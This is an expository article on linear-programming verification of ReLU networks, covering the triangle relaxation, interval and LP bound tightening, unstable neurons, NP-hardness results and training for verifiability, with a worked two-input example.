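# The linear programming verifier for ReLU networks: the triangle relaxation and the cost of solving it at scale

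## What must a verifier of a ReLU network prove, and why is it hard?

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. A ReLU network does this by alternating two steps. An affine map forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then applies max(0, z) to each sum, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A verifier tries to prove a statement about such a network for every input in some region, whereas testing covers only a sample. The most studied statement is robustness, which holds if no small change to an input changes the predicted class. Trained classifiers often lack it. An attacker who knows the weights can alter an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it, producing an adversarial example.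 Later attacks have tended to break defences that lack a proof, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) recount in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness. The linear programming verifier seeks a proof by replacing each ReLU with a few linear inequalities and minimising over all the values they allow.

### The network and the question

Write x for the input and number the layers from 1 to L. Every layer but the last computes

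z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ and h⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁾), starting from h⁽⁰⁾ = x.

Here W⁽ⁱ⁾ is a matrix of weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ is a vector of constants called biases, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Each entry of z⁽ⁱ⁾ is a pre-activation, the input to a ReLU. A pre-activation and its ReLU make up one neuron. The last layer has no ReLU. Its output f(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁾h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾ holds the class scores, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

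Now take an image x⁰ that the network correctly puts in class c, and let every pixel change by at most ε. For a rival class j, the margin is the score of c minus the score of j. The network is robust against j if the margin stays positive over the whole region, which comes down to the sign of a single number:

m* = the minimum of f_c(x) − f_j(x) over all x with |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

With ten classes there are nine rivals, and so nine minimisations. Subtracting row j of the last weight matrix from row c, and likewise for the biases, gives a network whose only output is the margin, written y from here on. The verifier must determine whether the minimum of y over the region is positive. The region is a box, described by two linear inequalities per pixel. A ball in the ordinary Euclidean distance has no such linear description, which is one reason for measuring changes pixel by pixel,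 as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, four neurons and one output. Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so the input region is the box with ε = 1 around (0, 0).

| Neuron | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Bias | Pre-activation | Weight of h in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
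| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | z1 = x1 + x2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | z2 = x1 − x2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | z3 = x1 + 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −3 | z4 = x2 − 3 | 1 |

The output is y = h3 − h1 − h2 + h4, with no bias. Two of the neurons cause no trouble. Since x1 is at least −1, z3 is at least 1 and h3 is simply x1 + 2. Since x2 is at most 1, z4 never rises above −2 and h4 is zero. What remains is

y = x1 + 2 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2),

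and the signs of z1 and z2 split the square into four cases.

- If z1 and z2 are both at least zero, then y = x1 + 2 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2 − x1. Adding the two conditions gives x1 ≥ 0, so y lies between 1 and 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, then h2 vanishes and y = 2 − x2. The conditions force x2 ≥ 0, and y again lies between 1 and 2.
- If z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, then h1 vanishes and y = 2 + x2, now with x2 ≤ 0.
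- If both are at most zero, then y = 2 + x1 with x1 ≤ 0.

The output y equals 2 minus the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so its true range is [1, 2], with the maximum at the centre (0, 0) and the minimum at points such as (1, 0). If y is a margin, the network is robust on this square. A verifier can establish that by proving any lower bound above zero, without finding the exact minimum of 1.

### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

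The hand calculation was short because only two neurons could switch. Each pattern of on and off neurons turns the network into a single linear function, and k neurons that could be either on or off allow up to 2ᵏ patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 ReLUs each. If all 300 could switch, there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. They reported that solvers that simply enumerate the cases run into this growth in practice.

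However, many patterns never occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, each neuron switches along a line in the plane, and ten lines cut the plane into at most 56 regions, compared with 1,024 conceivable patterns. In general, for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of linear pieces grows no faster than n to the power (ℓ − 1)d (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*). This is manageable for two inputs, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, which makes the exponent 784(ℓ − 1).

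Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could find the minimum without visiting the pieces. The standard evidence against this is NP-completeness. A problem is in NP if a short hint is enough to check a "yes" answer quickly, and NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Katz and colleagues stated that deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. (Robustness is the opposite answer, that no such input exists, so strictly it belongs to the mirror class, coNP. The difficulty is the same.)

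Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or". The original construction had a small sub-network meant to force every input close to 0 or 1, so that inputs could stand for truth values, but it let through values in between. The repaired version needs only one hidden layer, and it shows plainly where the hardness comes from:

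1. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute max(0, ½ − xᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − ½), the distance of xᵢ from ½. This reaches ½ only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1.
2. Each clause gets one ReLU, which computes max(0, 1 − s), where s adds up xᵢ for each plain variable in the clause and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. At inputs of 0 and 1 this penalty is zero if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
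3. The output is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the penalties. It never exceeds n/2, and it reaches n/2 only at an assignment that satisfies every clause.

The margin here is n/2 minus this output. Its minimum over the box is zero if the formula has a satisfying assignment and positive if it has none. An algorithm that always decided robustness would therefore also decide 3-SAT.

The other gap was that Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the hint, without showing that it can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, every remaining condition is linear, so the rest can be solved as a linear program in polynomial time. The same argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks in which the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the switching neurons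 rather than the affine maps, however large those maps are.

Later work has ruled out several cases in which verification might have been easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons, provided the network may be deep. Having few inputs helps, but Froese and colleagues show that going through the linear pieces one by one is still essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case). The difficulty does not depend on finely tuned weights either. In the single-author technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), Soltanalian adds a little random noise to every weight and bias and argues that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier can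 then be fast on average for every starting network.

Approximating the answer is also hard in the worst case. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers the smallest change to an image that fools a network, measured by adding up the size of the change to each pixel. It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 0.99 ln n of this minimum, where n is the number of neurons. Fast methods may still come close on particular networks.

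These are all worst-case results, and Soltanalian states that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Verification is easier in practice. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, describe current tools as scaling to networks with millions of parameters. Yet the organisers of the field's annual competition, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verification "remains an open problem". The two statements are compatible because a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a particular proof will be. The difficulty also depends on how the network was trained. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, pointed out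 that one exact verifier of that time was fast on networks trained with verification in mind and much slower on normally trained ones.

### What a verifier may answer

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every property. When an incomplete verifier fails to find a proof, it returns "unknown", even though the network may be robust. Complete verifiers usually run an incomplete one many times as a subroutine, most often within branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one.

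Verifiers are expected to be sound, and the competition's scoring reflects this. Ladner and colleagues give 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Soundness proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, but networks and verifiers use rounded floating-point arithmetic. The two can give different results very close to the boundary between satisfying and violating a property. The organisers changed their rules in 2026 because a tolerance for rounding errors could allow both a proof and a counterexample for the same property to count as correct.

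### Bounds from two sides

The margin at any input in the region is an upper bound on m*, because m* is the minimum over the region. Attacks search for inputs that lower this bound. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the box. On the small network, the input (0.5, 0) gives y = 1.5, so m* ≤ 1.5, and moving to (1, 0) lowers the bound to 1. This is the true minimum, but the attack does not prove it. An input with a negative margin would be a counterexample, showing that the network is not robust. If an attack finds no such input, the network may be robust or the search may have missed one.

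A proof needs a lower bound on m*, which a linear program can provide. A linear program minimizes a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The allowed points form a convex set with flat faces, so every point on the line segment between two allowed points is also allowed. A ReLU does not fit this form. The pairs (z, h) = (−2, 0) and (2, 2) both satisfy h = max(0, z), but their midpoint (0, 1) does not. A relaxation therefore replaces the exact set with a larger convex one that contains every combination of values the network can take and some that it cannot. The minimum over the larger set is never above m*, because the set still contains the point where the network attains m*. A positive relaxed minimum therefore proves robustness. A negative one is inconclusive, since it may occur at a point that no input produces.

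How loose the bound is depends on how much the relaxation enlarges the set. A crude relaxation of the small network keeps only the separate range of each neuron: h1 and h2 between 0 and 2, h3 between 1 and 3, and h4 equal to 0. The lowest output is then 1 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −3, which is a valid lower bound on the true minimum of 1 but too loose to serve as a proof. No input comes near that point, because h3 = 1 requires x1 = −1, while h1 = h2 = 2 would require x1 = 2, which is outside the square. The triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound by tying each h to its own z, and the shape of each triangle depends on the range of that z.

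## How do bounds show which ReLUs are linear, inactive or unstable?

A ReLU bends only at zero. If its pre-activation z keeps one sign over the whole input region, the ReLU is a linear function there, and a linear program can represent it exactly. To find out, the verifier computes two numbers for each neuron, l and u, that provably enclose z for every input in the region. The signs of these pre-activation bounds give three cases:

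- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active. Its output always equals its input, so it contributes the equation h = z.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive. It contributes the constant 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The bounds leave both behaviours open, so the program needs a relaxation, namely a triangle of allowed pairs (z, h) whose corners depend on l and u.

A neuron is stable if it is either active or inactive. MIPVerify, the verifier from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), uses this classification. Definitions vary slightly at the boundary. For instance, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) counts a neuron as active only if l is strictly positive. This does not affect the linear program, because at l = 0 the triangle reduces to the line h = z.

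In the running network, the classes are as follows.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | l | u | Class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 + x2 | −2 | 2 | unstable | relaxation |
| 2 | x1 − x2 | −2 | 2 | unstable | relaxation |
| 3 | x1 + 2 | 1 | 3 | active | h3 = x1 + 2 |
| 4 | x2 − 3 | −4 | −2 | inactive | h4 = 0 |

Only neurons 1 and 2 can make the linear program's minimum differ from the true minimum. If every neuron were stable, the two would be equal. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) explain in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that a verifier can remove a layer whose neurons are all stable by multiplying its weights into the next layer's.

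### The class belongs to the region

The same neuron can be unstable on one region and stable on another. Suppose the input box is centred on (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0), and both inputs may move by at most ε. Then z1 and z2 each range over 0.5 ± 2ε, z3 over 2.5 ± ε and z4 over −3 ± ε. All four neurons are stable up to ε = 0.25. Neurons 1 and 2 become unstable beyond that, neuron 3 once ε exceeds 2.5, and neuron 4 once it exceeds 3. At ε = 0.2 the output is exactly 2 − x1, so we can compute its range, [1.3, 1.7], without any relaxation.

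For a fixed network and input point, the box for a larger ε contains the box for a smaller one, so each neuron's true range widens or stays the same as ε grows. The number of neurons that actually switch between active and inactive within the box therefore never falls.

Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the choice of region matters. They used a network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With bounds computed for the box around each image, their exact solver took 0.08 seconds per image on average, not counting the time to compute the bounds. When they computed the bounds once for all possible images and imposed the box only afterwards, the average time rose to 56 seconds, and the average number of subproblems in the search rose from about 2 to about 650.

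### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest way to obtain bounds is interval bound propagation, which works through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the outputs of the previous layer lie between p and q, entry by entry. Split the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺, with every negative weight set to zero, and its negative part W⁻, with every positive weight set to zero. Then

l = W⁺p + W⁻q + b and u = W⁺q + W⁻p + b.

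The lower bound uses the smallest value of each input with a positive weight and the largest value of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound does the reverse. For z2 = x1 − x2 on the original square, this gives l = 1·(−1) + (−1)·1 = −2 and u = 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2. The input bounds for the next layer are then p = max(0, l) and q = max(0, u).

In the first layer these bounds are exact. The inputs of a box vary independently, so some corner of the box has every positively weighted input at its minimum and every negatively weighted one at its maximum. That corner is a genuine input, and z reaches l there. For a box of radius ε around x⁰, the first-layer formulas reduce to

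l, u = z(x⁰) ∓ ε · (sum of the absolute weights into the neuron).

A first-layer neuron is stable exactly when |z(x⁰)| is at least ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

From the second layer on, the formulas treat their inputs as independent, although all of them depend on the same x. In the running network, the interval for the output y is [−3, 3], but the true range is [1, 2]. If y fed a fifth ReLU, so that z5 = y, interval arithmetic would class neuron 5 as unstable, even though it is active at every input. "Unstable" therefore means only that the bounds do not prove the neuron stable. Any neuron they class as stable is stable, because the bounds themselves are proved.

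The looseness tends to build up with depth. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

u − l = |W|(q − p),

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Each layer adds up the widths of its inputs' intervals, scaled by the weights, and no cancellation ever reduces the total. A ReLU narrows an interval when it cuts off the negative part, but this is often too little to compensate. Plate and colleagues report that interval bounds typically grow exponentially with the number of layers.

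A verifier can recover some of the lost cancellation with little computation. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network with one input x in [0, 1], two hidden neurons with pre-activations x + 2 and 2 − x, and an output that adds them. Plain interval arithmetic puts the output between 3 and 5. But both neurons are active, so a verifier can substitute their formulas and find that the output is (x + 2) + (2 − x) = 4 for every x. This substitution works only through active neurons, so it doesn't help with z5, where the cancellation is lost at neurons 1 and 2.

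### Tightening the bounds with linear programs

A linear program can represent the dependence that intervals discard. To bound a neuron, the verifier minimises and then maximises its z over the relaxation of all earlier layers. As with any relaxation, the minimum is a valid lower bound and the maximum a valid upper bound.

The input to neuron 5 is z5 = x1 + 2 − h1 − h2. The upper sides of the two first-layer triangles are h1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/2. Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so z5 ≥ 0. The relaxation also requires h1 + h2 to be at least 0 and at least 2x1, so z5 is at most both 2 + x1 and 2 − x1, and therefore at most 2. The linear programs return [0, 2]. The true minimum of z5 is 1, but a lower bound of 0 is enough to show that neuron 5 is active, so the verifier can replace its triangle with the equation h5 = z5.

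Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built bound tightening of this kind into a verifier called Planet:

1. Interval arithmetic gives every node of the network a starting pair of bounds.
2. Planet builds a linear program for the whole network from these bounds.
3. It solves the program twice for each node, once to minimise the node's value and once to maximise it.
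4. It rebuilds the program with the narrower bounds and starts another round.

The rounds continue until the changes in all the bounds add up to less than 1.0. To limit the time spent on very large networks, Planet also stops after 5,000 node updates, provided that every node has been updated at least three times. Stopping at any point is safe because the bounds are valid after every update. The 1.0 threshold applies to the total change over all nodes, so how strict it is depends on the size of the network and the scale of its values.

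Ehlers also includes the property among the constraints. Planet searches for a counterexample, so it can add any condition that a counterexample must satisfy, such as a margin of zero or less. The resulting bounds hold only for inputs that might violate the property, but the search needs only those inputs, and Ehlers notes that the bounds can be tighter than those computed without the property. Repeated rounds are most useful when the property is included. Without it, a verifier that goes through the layers in order and updates each triangle along the way finishes in one pass, because each layer's bounds depend only on the layers before it. The property adds a constraint on the output, so new bounds in a late layer can narrow those in an early one.

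Linear programs can also fail to show that a neuron never switches. If the pre-activation of neuron 5 were y − 0.5, its true range would be [0.5, 1.5], but the linear programs would return [−0.5, 1.5]. A verifier can resolve such cases by keeping the exact on/off choice of earlier neurons in the program, but this makes it a mixed-integer linear program, which is much harder to solve. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) uses mixed-integer programming to tighten bounds for networks on which existing bound propagation methods give bounds that are too loose.

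Xiao and colleagues compared the methods on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, again with ε = 0.1. They reported the average number of unstable neurons per image under each method.

| Hidden layer | ReLUs | Plain intervals | Intervals with substitution | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,136 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 61.14 |
| 2 | 1,568 | 188.44 | 185.96 | 185.30 |
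| 3 | 100 | 69.96 | 43.40 | 31.73 |

All three methods agree on the first layer, where intervals are exact. By the third layer, the number of neurons classed as unstable is more than twice as high with plain intervals as with linear programs. Xiao and colleagues label the last column "exact" after the exact verifier that produced it, but that verifier computed its bounds with linear programs, so its counts for layers 2 and 3 may include neurons that never switch.

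Even with the tightest bounds, the unstable share also rises with depth, from about 2% in the first layer to 12% in the second and 32% in the third. These figures come from a single architecture, whose layers also differ in kind and size.

### Spending effort only where the sign is in doubt

Two linear programs per neuron take far longer than interval arithmetic, and for many neurons they are wasted. Once a verifier knows that l ≥ 0, the neuron contributes h = z whether l is 0.1 or 10. Tjeng and colleagues exploit this with a scheme that they call progressive bounds tightening. The verifier has a list of bounding methods, ordered from cheapest to most expensive, and treats each neuron as follows:

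1. Compute an upper bound with the cheapest method. If it is at most zero, the neuron is inactive and the work is done.
2. Otherwise compute a lower bound with the same method. If it is at least zero, the neuron is active and the work is done.
3. If the sign is still open, move to the next method and keep the best bounds found so far.
4. If the last method leaves the sign open, class the neuron as unstable and use the best bounds available.

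The experiments used two bounding methods in order, interval arithmetic and then linear programming. First-layer neurons never reach the second method, since their interval bounds cannot be improved. In the running example network, interval arithmetic is enough for neurons 1 to 4, and only neuron 5 would need linear programs.

To measure the effect, Tjeng and colleagues switched the scheme off and used linear programs for every neuron. On the MNIST network with ε = 0.1, the average time to compute the bounds for an image rose from 3.44 to 7.66 seconds. The exact search that followed needed the same average number of subproblems either way, so the shortcut did not weaken the verifier. But this network suited the scheme well because its training had left about 97% of its neurons stable. Where more neurons are unstable, more of them need linear programs, so the scheme should save less time.

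For neurons that remain unstable, the values of l and u matter as well as their signs. The exact program of Tjeng and colleagues uses l and u separately for each neuron. Several earlier verifiers replaced both with a single number M, the larger of −l and u. Making that substitution raised the average total time from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds.

Current verifiers usually obtain their bounds by linear bound propagation, which needs no solver and carries linear functions of the input through the layers instead of plain ranges. They tend to compute the bounds of hidden neurons only once, at the start, and then concentrate on bounding the output. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, explain that hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so updating all their bounds for each new subproblem takes more computation than the tighter bounds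 justify. As a result, a neuron that the initial bounds wrongly classify as unstable stays classified that way unless the verifier splits on it. Clip-and-Verify is designed to make later updates fast enough to be worthwhile.

### How many neurons are unstable in practice

The following averages, all for MNIST with ε = 0.1, come from Tjeng and colleagues. The percentages follow from their counts.

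| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | on a bound from linear programming | 4,804 | 121 | 2.5% |
| Small convolutional | on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 11.4% |
| Large convolutional | on a bound from linear programming | 48,064 | 312 | 0.6% |
| Two layers of 200 neurons | on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 13.8% |
| One layer of 500 neurons | on a bound from semidefinite programming | 500 | 298 | 59.5% |

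The total number of ReLUs in a network is a poor predictor of how many are unstable. The network with 48,064 ReLUs has about as many unstable ones as the network with 500. In the 500-ReLU network, all 298 unstable ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, because they are in a single hidden layer where the bounds are exact.

Training strongly affects the number of unstable neurons. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on adversarial examples has more than four times as many unstable neurons, and verifying an image took 136 seconds on average instead of 3.5. When Xiao and colleagues trained this architecture on adversarial examples, they found an average of 1,518 unstable neurons over the 100 images they checked. Adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights cut this to 505. They introduced the penalty mainly to produce zero weights,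 which make the solver's programs smaller. It probably also helps stability because, under the first-layer formula, smaller absolute weights give narrower ranges.

For a fixed network, increasing ε can add unstable neurons but cannot remove them. Xiao and colleagues found averages of 278, 198 and 161 unstable neurons at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but they trained a separate network for each ε. The decline therefore reflects differences between the networks and does not show that larger regions are easier.

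Zhou and colleagues give a more recent example, a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, in which 800 to 1,600 neurons are unstable. That is 13% to 26% of the total, a larger share than in any of the convolutional networks of Tjeng and colleagues.

### Training for stability, and its price

Since training has so much influence, a developer can aim for stability directly. Xiao and colleagues add a term to the training objective for each neuron:

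−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u of a neuron's lower and upper bounds is negative when the neuron is unstable and positive when both bounds have the same sign. A training penalty based on this product is close to 1 for a neuron whose bounds lie far on either side of zero and close to −1 for one that is clearly stable. The penalty changes smoothly, unlike a count of unstable neurons, so gradient-based training can reduce it. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to run during training. Because interval arithmetic overestimates each neuron's range, the penalty affects every neuron that can switch and some that cannot.

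They compared networks trained with and without this term. In the table, "proved robust" is the share of test images that the exact verifier certified within 120 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour images in ten classes.

| Data and ε | Unstable neurons | Test accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 98.94% → 98.68% | 91.58% → 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 98.40% → 98.10% | 86.45% → 89.79% |
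| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 97.75% → 97.33% | 77.99% → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 64.64% → 61.12% | 45.53% → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 50.69% → 40.45% | 7.09% → 20.27% |

On MNIST, the penalty lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point and made verification 4 to 13 times faster. A heavier penalty at ε = 0.1 left 16% as many unstable neurons and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. The results on CIFAR-10 were much less favourable. At ε = 8/255, the network lost ten percentage points of accuracy, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for these images may need more unstable neurons.

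The share of images proved robust can rise without the network becoming more robust. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, that share nearly tripled, while the share that withstood a strong attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra proofs mainly to speed, since the verifier finished within its 120-second limit on many more images. For the network trained without the penalty, the true share of robust images could be anywhere between the 7.09% proved robust and the 31.28% that withstood the attack.

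## What is the triangle relaxation, and why is it the tightest for one neuron?

For an unstable neuron, the verifier has bounds l < 0 < u on the pre-activation z and needs linear inequalities that hold for every pair (z, h) the neuron can produce. Between l and u, the graph of h = max(0, z) consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and the other from (0, 0) to (u, u). The triangle relaxation includes every point in the triangle formed by these segments and the line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

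### Three inequalities from the graph

A ReLU's output is never negative and never smaller than its input, so h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These two inequalities hold for every z and do not depend on the bounds. An upper limit on h does depend on them, because h grows without limit as z grows. The graph bends upwards at zero, so it never rises above the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). That line has slope u/(u − l) and reaches zero at z = l. The full set is therefore

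h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three lines meet in pairs at the triangle's corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The inequalities keep z between l and u, so the linear program needs no separate limits on z. For neurons 1 and 2 of the running network, with bounds −2 and 2, the third inequality is h ≤ (z + 2)/2.

Ehlers proposed these constraints in 2017 for his verifier Planet, and some papers still call them the "Planet relaxation", including *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) and Zhou and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify. Others, including *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), call them the "Δ-relaxation", after their triangular shape.

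### Why no smaller convex set will do

The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph on [l, u], meaning the smallest convex set that contains the graph.

The triangle is convex and contains the graph, so the hull cannot be larger than the triangle. To see that it cannot be smaller either, take any convex set that contains the graph. It contains the three corners, because they lie on the graph, and so it contains every weighted average of them. It remains to show that every point (z, h) of the triangle is such an average. The weights are

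- (h − z)/(−l) on the corner (l, 0),
- h/u on the corner (u, u),
- 1 − h/u − (h − z)/(−l) on the corner (0, 0).

The three weights add up to 1, and the weighted average they produce is (z, h). The first weight is non-negative exactly when h ≥ z, and the second exactly when h ≥ 0. Multiplying the third by −lu and rearranging shows that it is non-negative exactly when h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). So the weights are valid exactly when (z, h) satisfies the three inequalities of the triangle.

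On [−2, 2], for example, every convex relaxation must include (0, 1), the midpoint of (−2, 0) and (2, 2), although no input produces that point.

Salman and colleagues prove more generally that, for any bounded activation function, the hull is the region between the greatest convex function below the graph and the smallest concave function above it. For the ReLU, the lower function is max(0, z) itself and the upper one is the sloping line.

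The proof takes l and u as given. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) calls the triangle the strongest convex description "given only interval bounds". If the bounds are too wide, the triangle is too large, and the verifier may use a triangle unnecessarily for a neuron that is always active.

### What "tightest" leaves out

The result covers only one neuron's pair (z, h) and doesn't account for which inputs produced z. At the input (1, −1) of the running network, z1 = 0, so the triangle allows h1 to be anything from 0 to 1. But (1, −1) is a corner of the input square, and a corner is not an average of other points in the square. The convex hull of the true triples (x1, x2, h1) therefore allows only the correct value, h1 = 0, at that corner. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues show in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural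 networks* that this gap can be arbitrarily large. If z is the sum of d inputs, with d even and each input in [−γ, γ], the true output is 0 at some corners where the triangle allows γd/2. Neuron 1 is the case d = 2 and γ = 1.

The result also applies to only one neuron at a time. At the input (0, 0), both z1 and z2 are zero, and the two triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1, a total of 2. But the true values satisfy h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 everywhere in the square. Averages of true points satisfy the same inequality, so a convex set that described both neurons together could limit the total at (0, 0) to 1.

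Salman and colleagues show that separate triangles are jointly the tightest choice for a layer if its pre-activations can take every combination of values within their intervals. The running network doesn't meet this condition, because z1 and z2 never reach 2 together. Constraints on several neurons, or on the inputs to z, can recover some of the lost tightness but require more computation.

### How loose the triangle is

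One measure of looseness is the largest vertical distance between the sloping line and the ReLU. To the left of zero, the ReLU is flat and the line rises, so the distance grows. To the right, the ReLU climbs with slope 1 and the line climbs more slowly, so the distance shrinks. The maximum is therefore at z = 0, where it equals

largest error = −lu/(u − l).

The area of the triangle is another measure. A vertical cut at z = 0 has this length and divides the triangle into two smaller ones, whose widths add up to u − l. The area is half the product of the two:

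area = −lu/2.

| Bounds | Largest error | Area |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 1 | 2 |
| [−1, 2] | 0.67 | 1 |
| [−0.5, 2] | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| [−0.1, 2] | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| [−0.1, 20] | 0.0995 | 1 |

Both measures fall to zero if one bound approaches zero while the other stays fixed. The largest error is always smaller than both −l and u, so a neuron that can barely switch on or barely switch off introduces little error, however far its other bound lies from zero. The area can still be large in that case. For example, the triangles for [−1, 2] and [−0.1, 20] have the same area, but the largest error of the second is about a seventh that of the first.

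For a given z, the triangle can overestimate h but never underestimate it. When a verifier minimises the output of a network with one hidden layer, an overestimate can lower the result if the neuron's output weight is negative, because raising h then lowers the output. If the weight is positive, the minimum uses the lowest allowed h, which is the true value max(0, z). Neurons 1 and 2 both have weight −1, so both triangles loosen the lower bound on y.

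### The same triangle from an exact program

A mixed-integer linear program can represent an unstable ReLU exactly by adding a variable a that must be 0 or 1. The encoding in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* is

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a) and a ∈ {0, 1}.

In the inactive state, a = 0 and the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0. Combined with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. In the active state, a = 1 and the fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z. Combined with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. At z = 0, either value of a works and gives h = 0.

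Now suppose the verifier drops the whole-number condition and lets a take any value from 0 to 1. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) derives the resulting upper limit on h as follows:

1. Fix z. The limit u·a rises as a grows, while the limit z − l(1 − a) falls, because l is negative.
2. The value of a that leaves the most room for h is the one at which the two limits are equal. Solving u·a = z − l(1 − a) gives a = (z − l)/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1.
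3. At that value, both limits equal u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle.

Any h between max(0, z) and this limit satisfies all the constraints with the same a, so eliminating a leaves exactly the triangle. For z = 0 on [−2, 2], the relaxed program can set h = 1 and a = ½, halfway between off and on. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) calls the equivalence a folklore result and proves it directly. A verifier can therefore remove a from the linear program without weakening the relaxation, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) points out.

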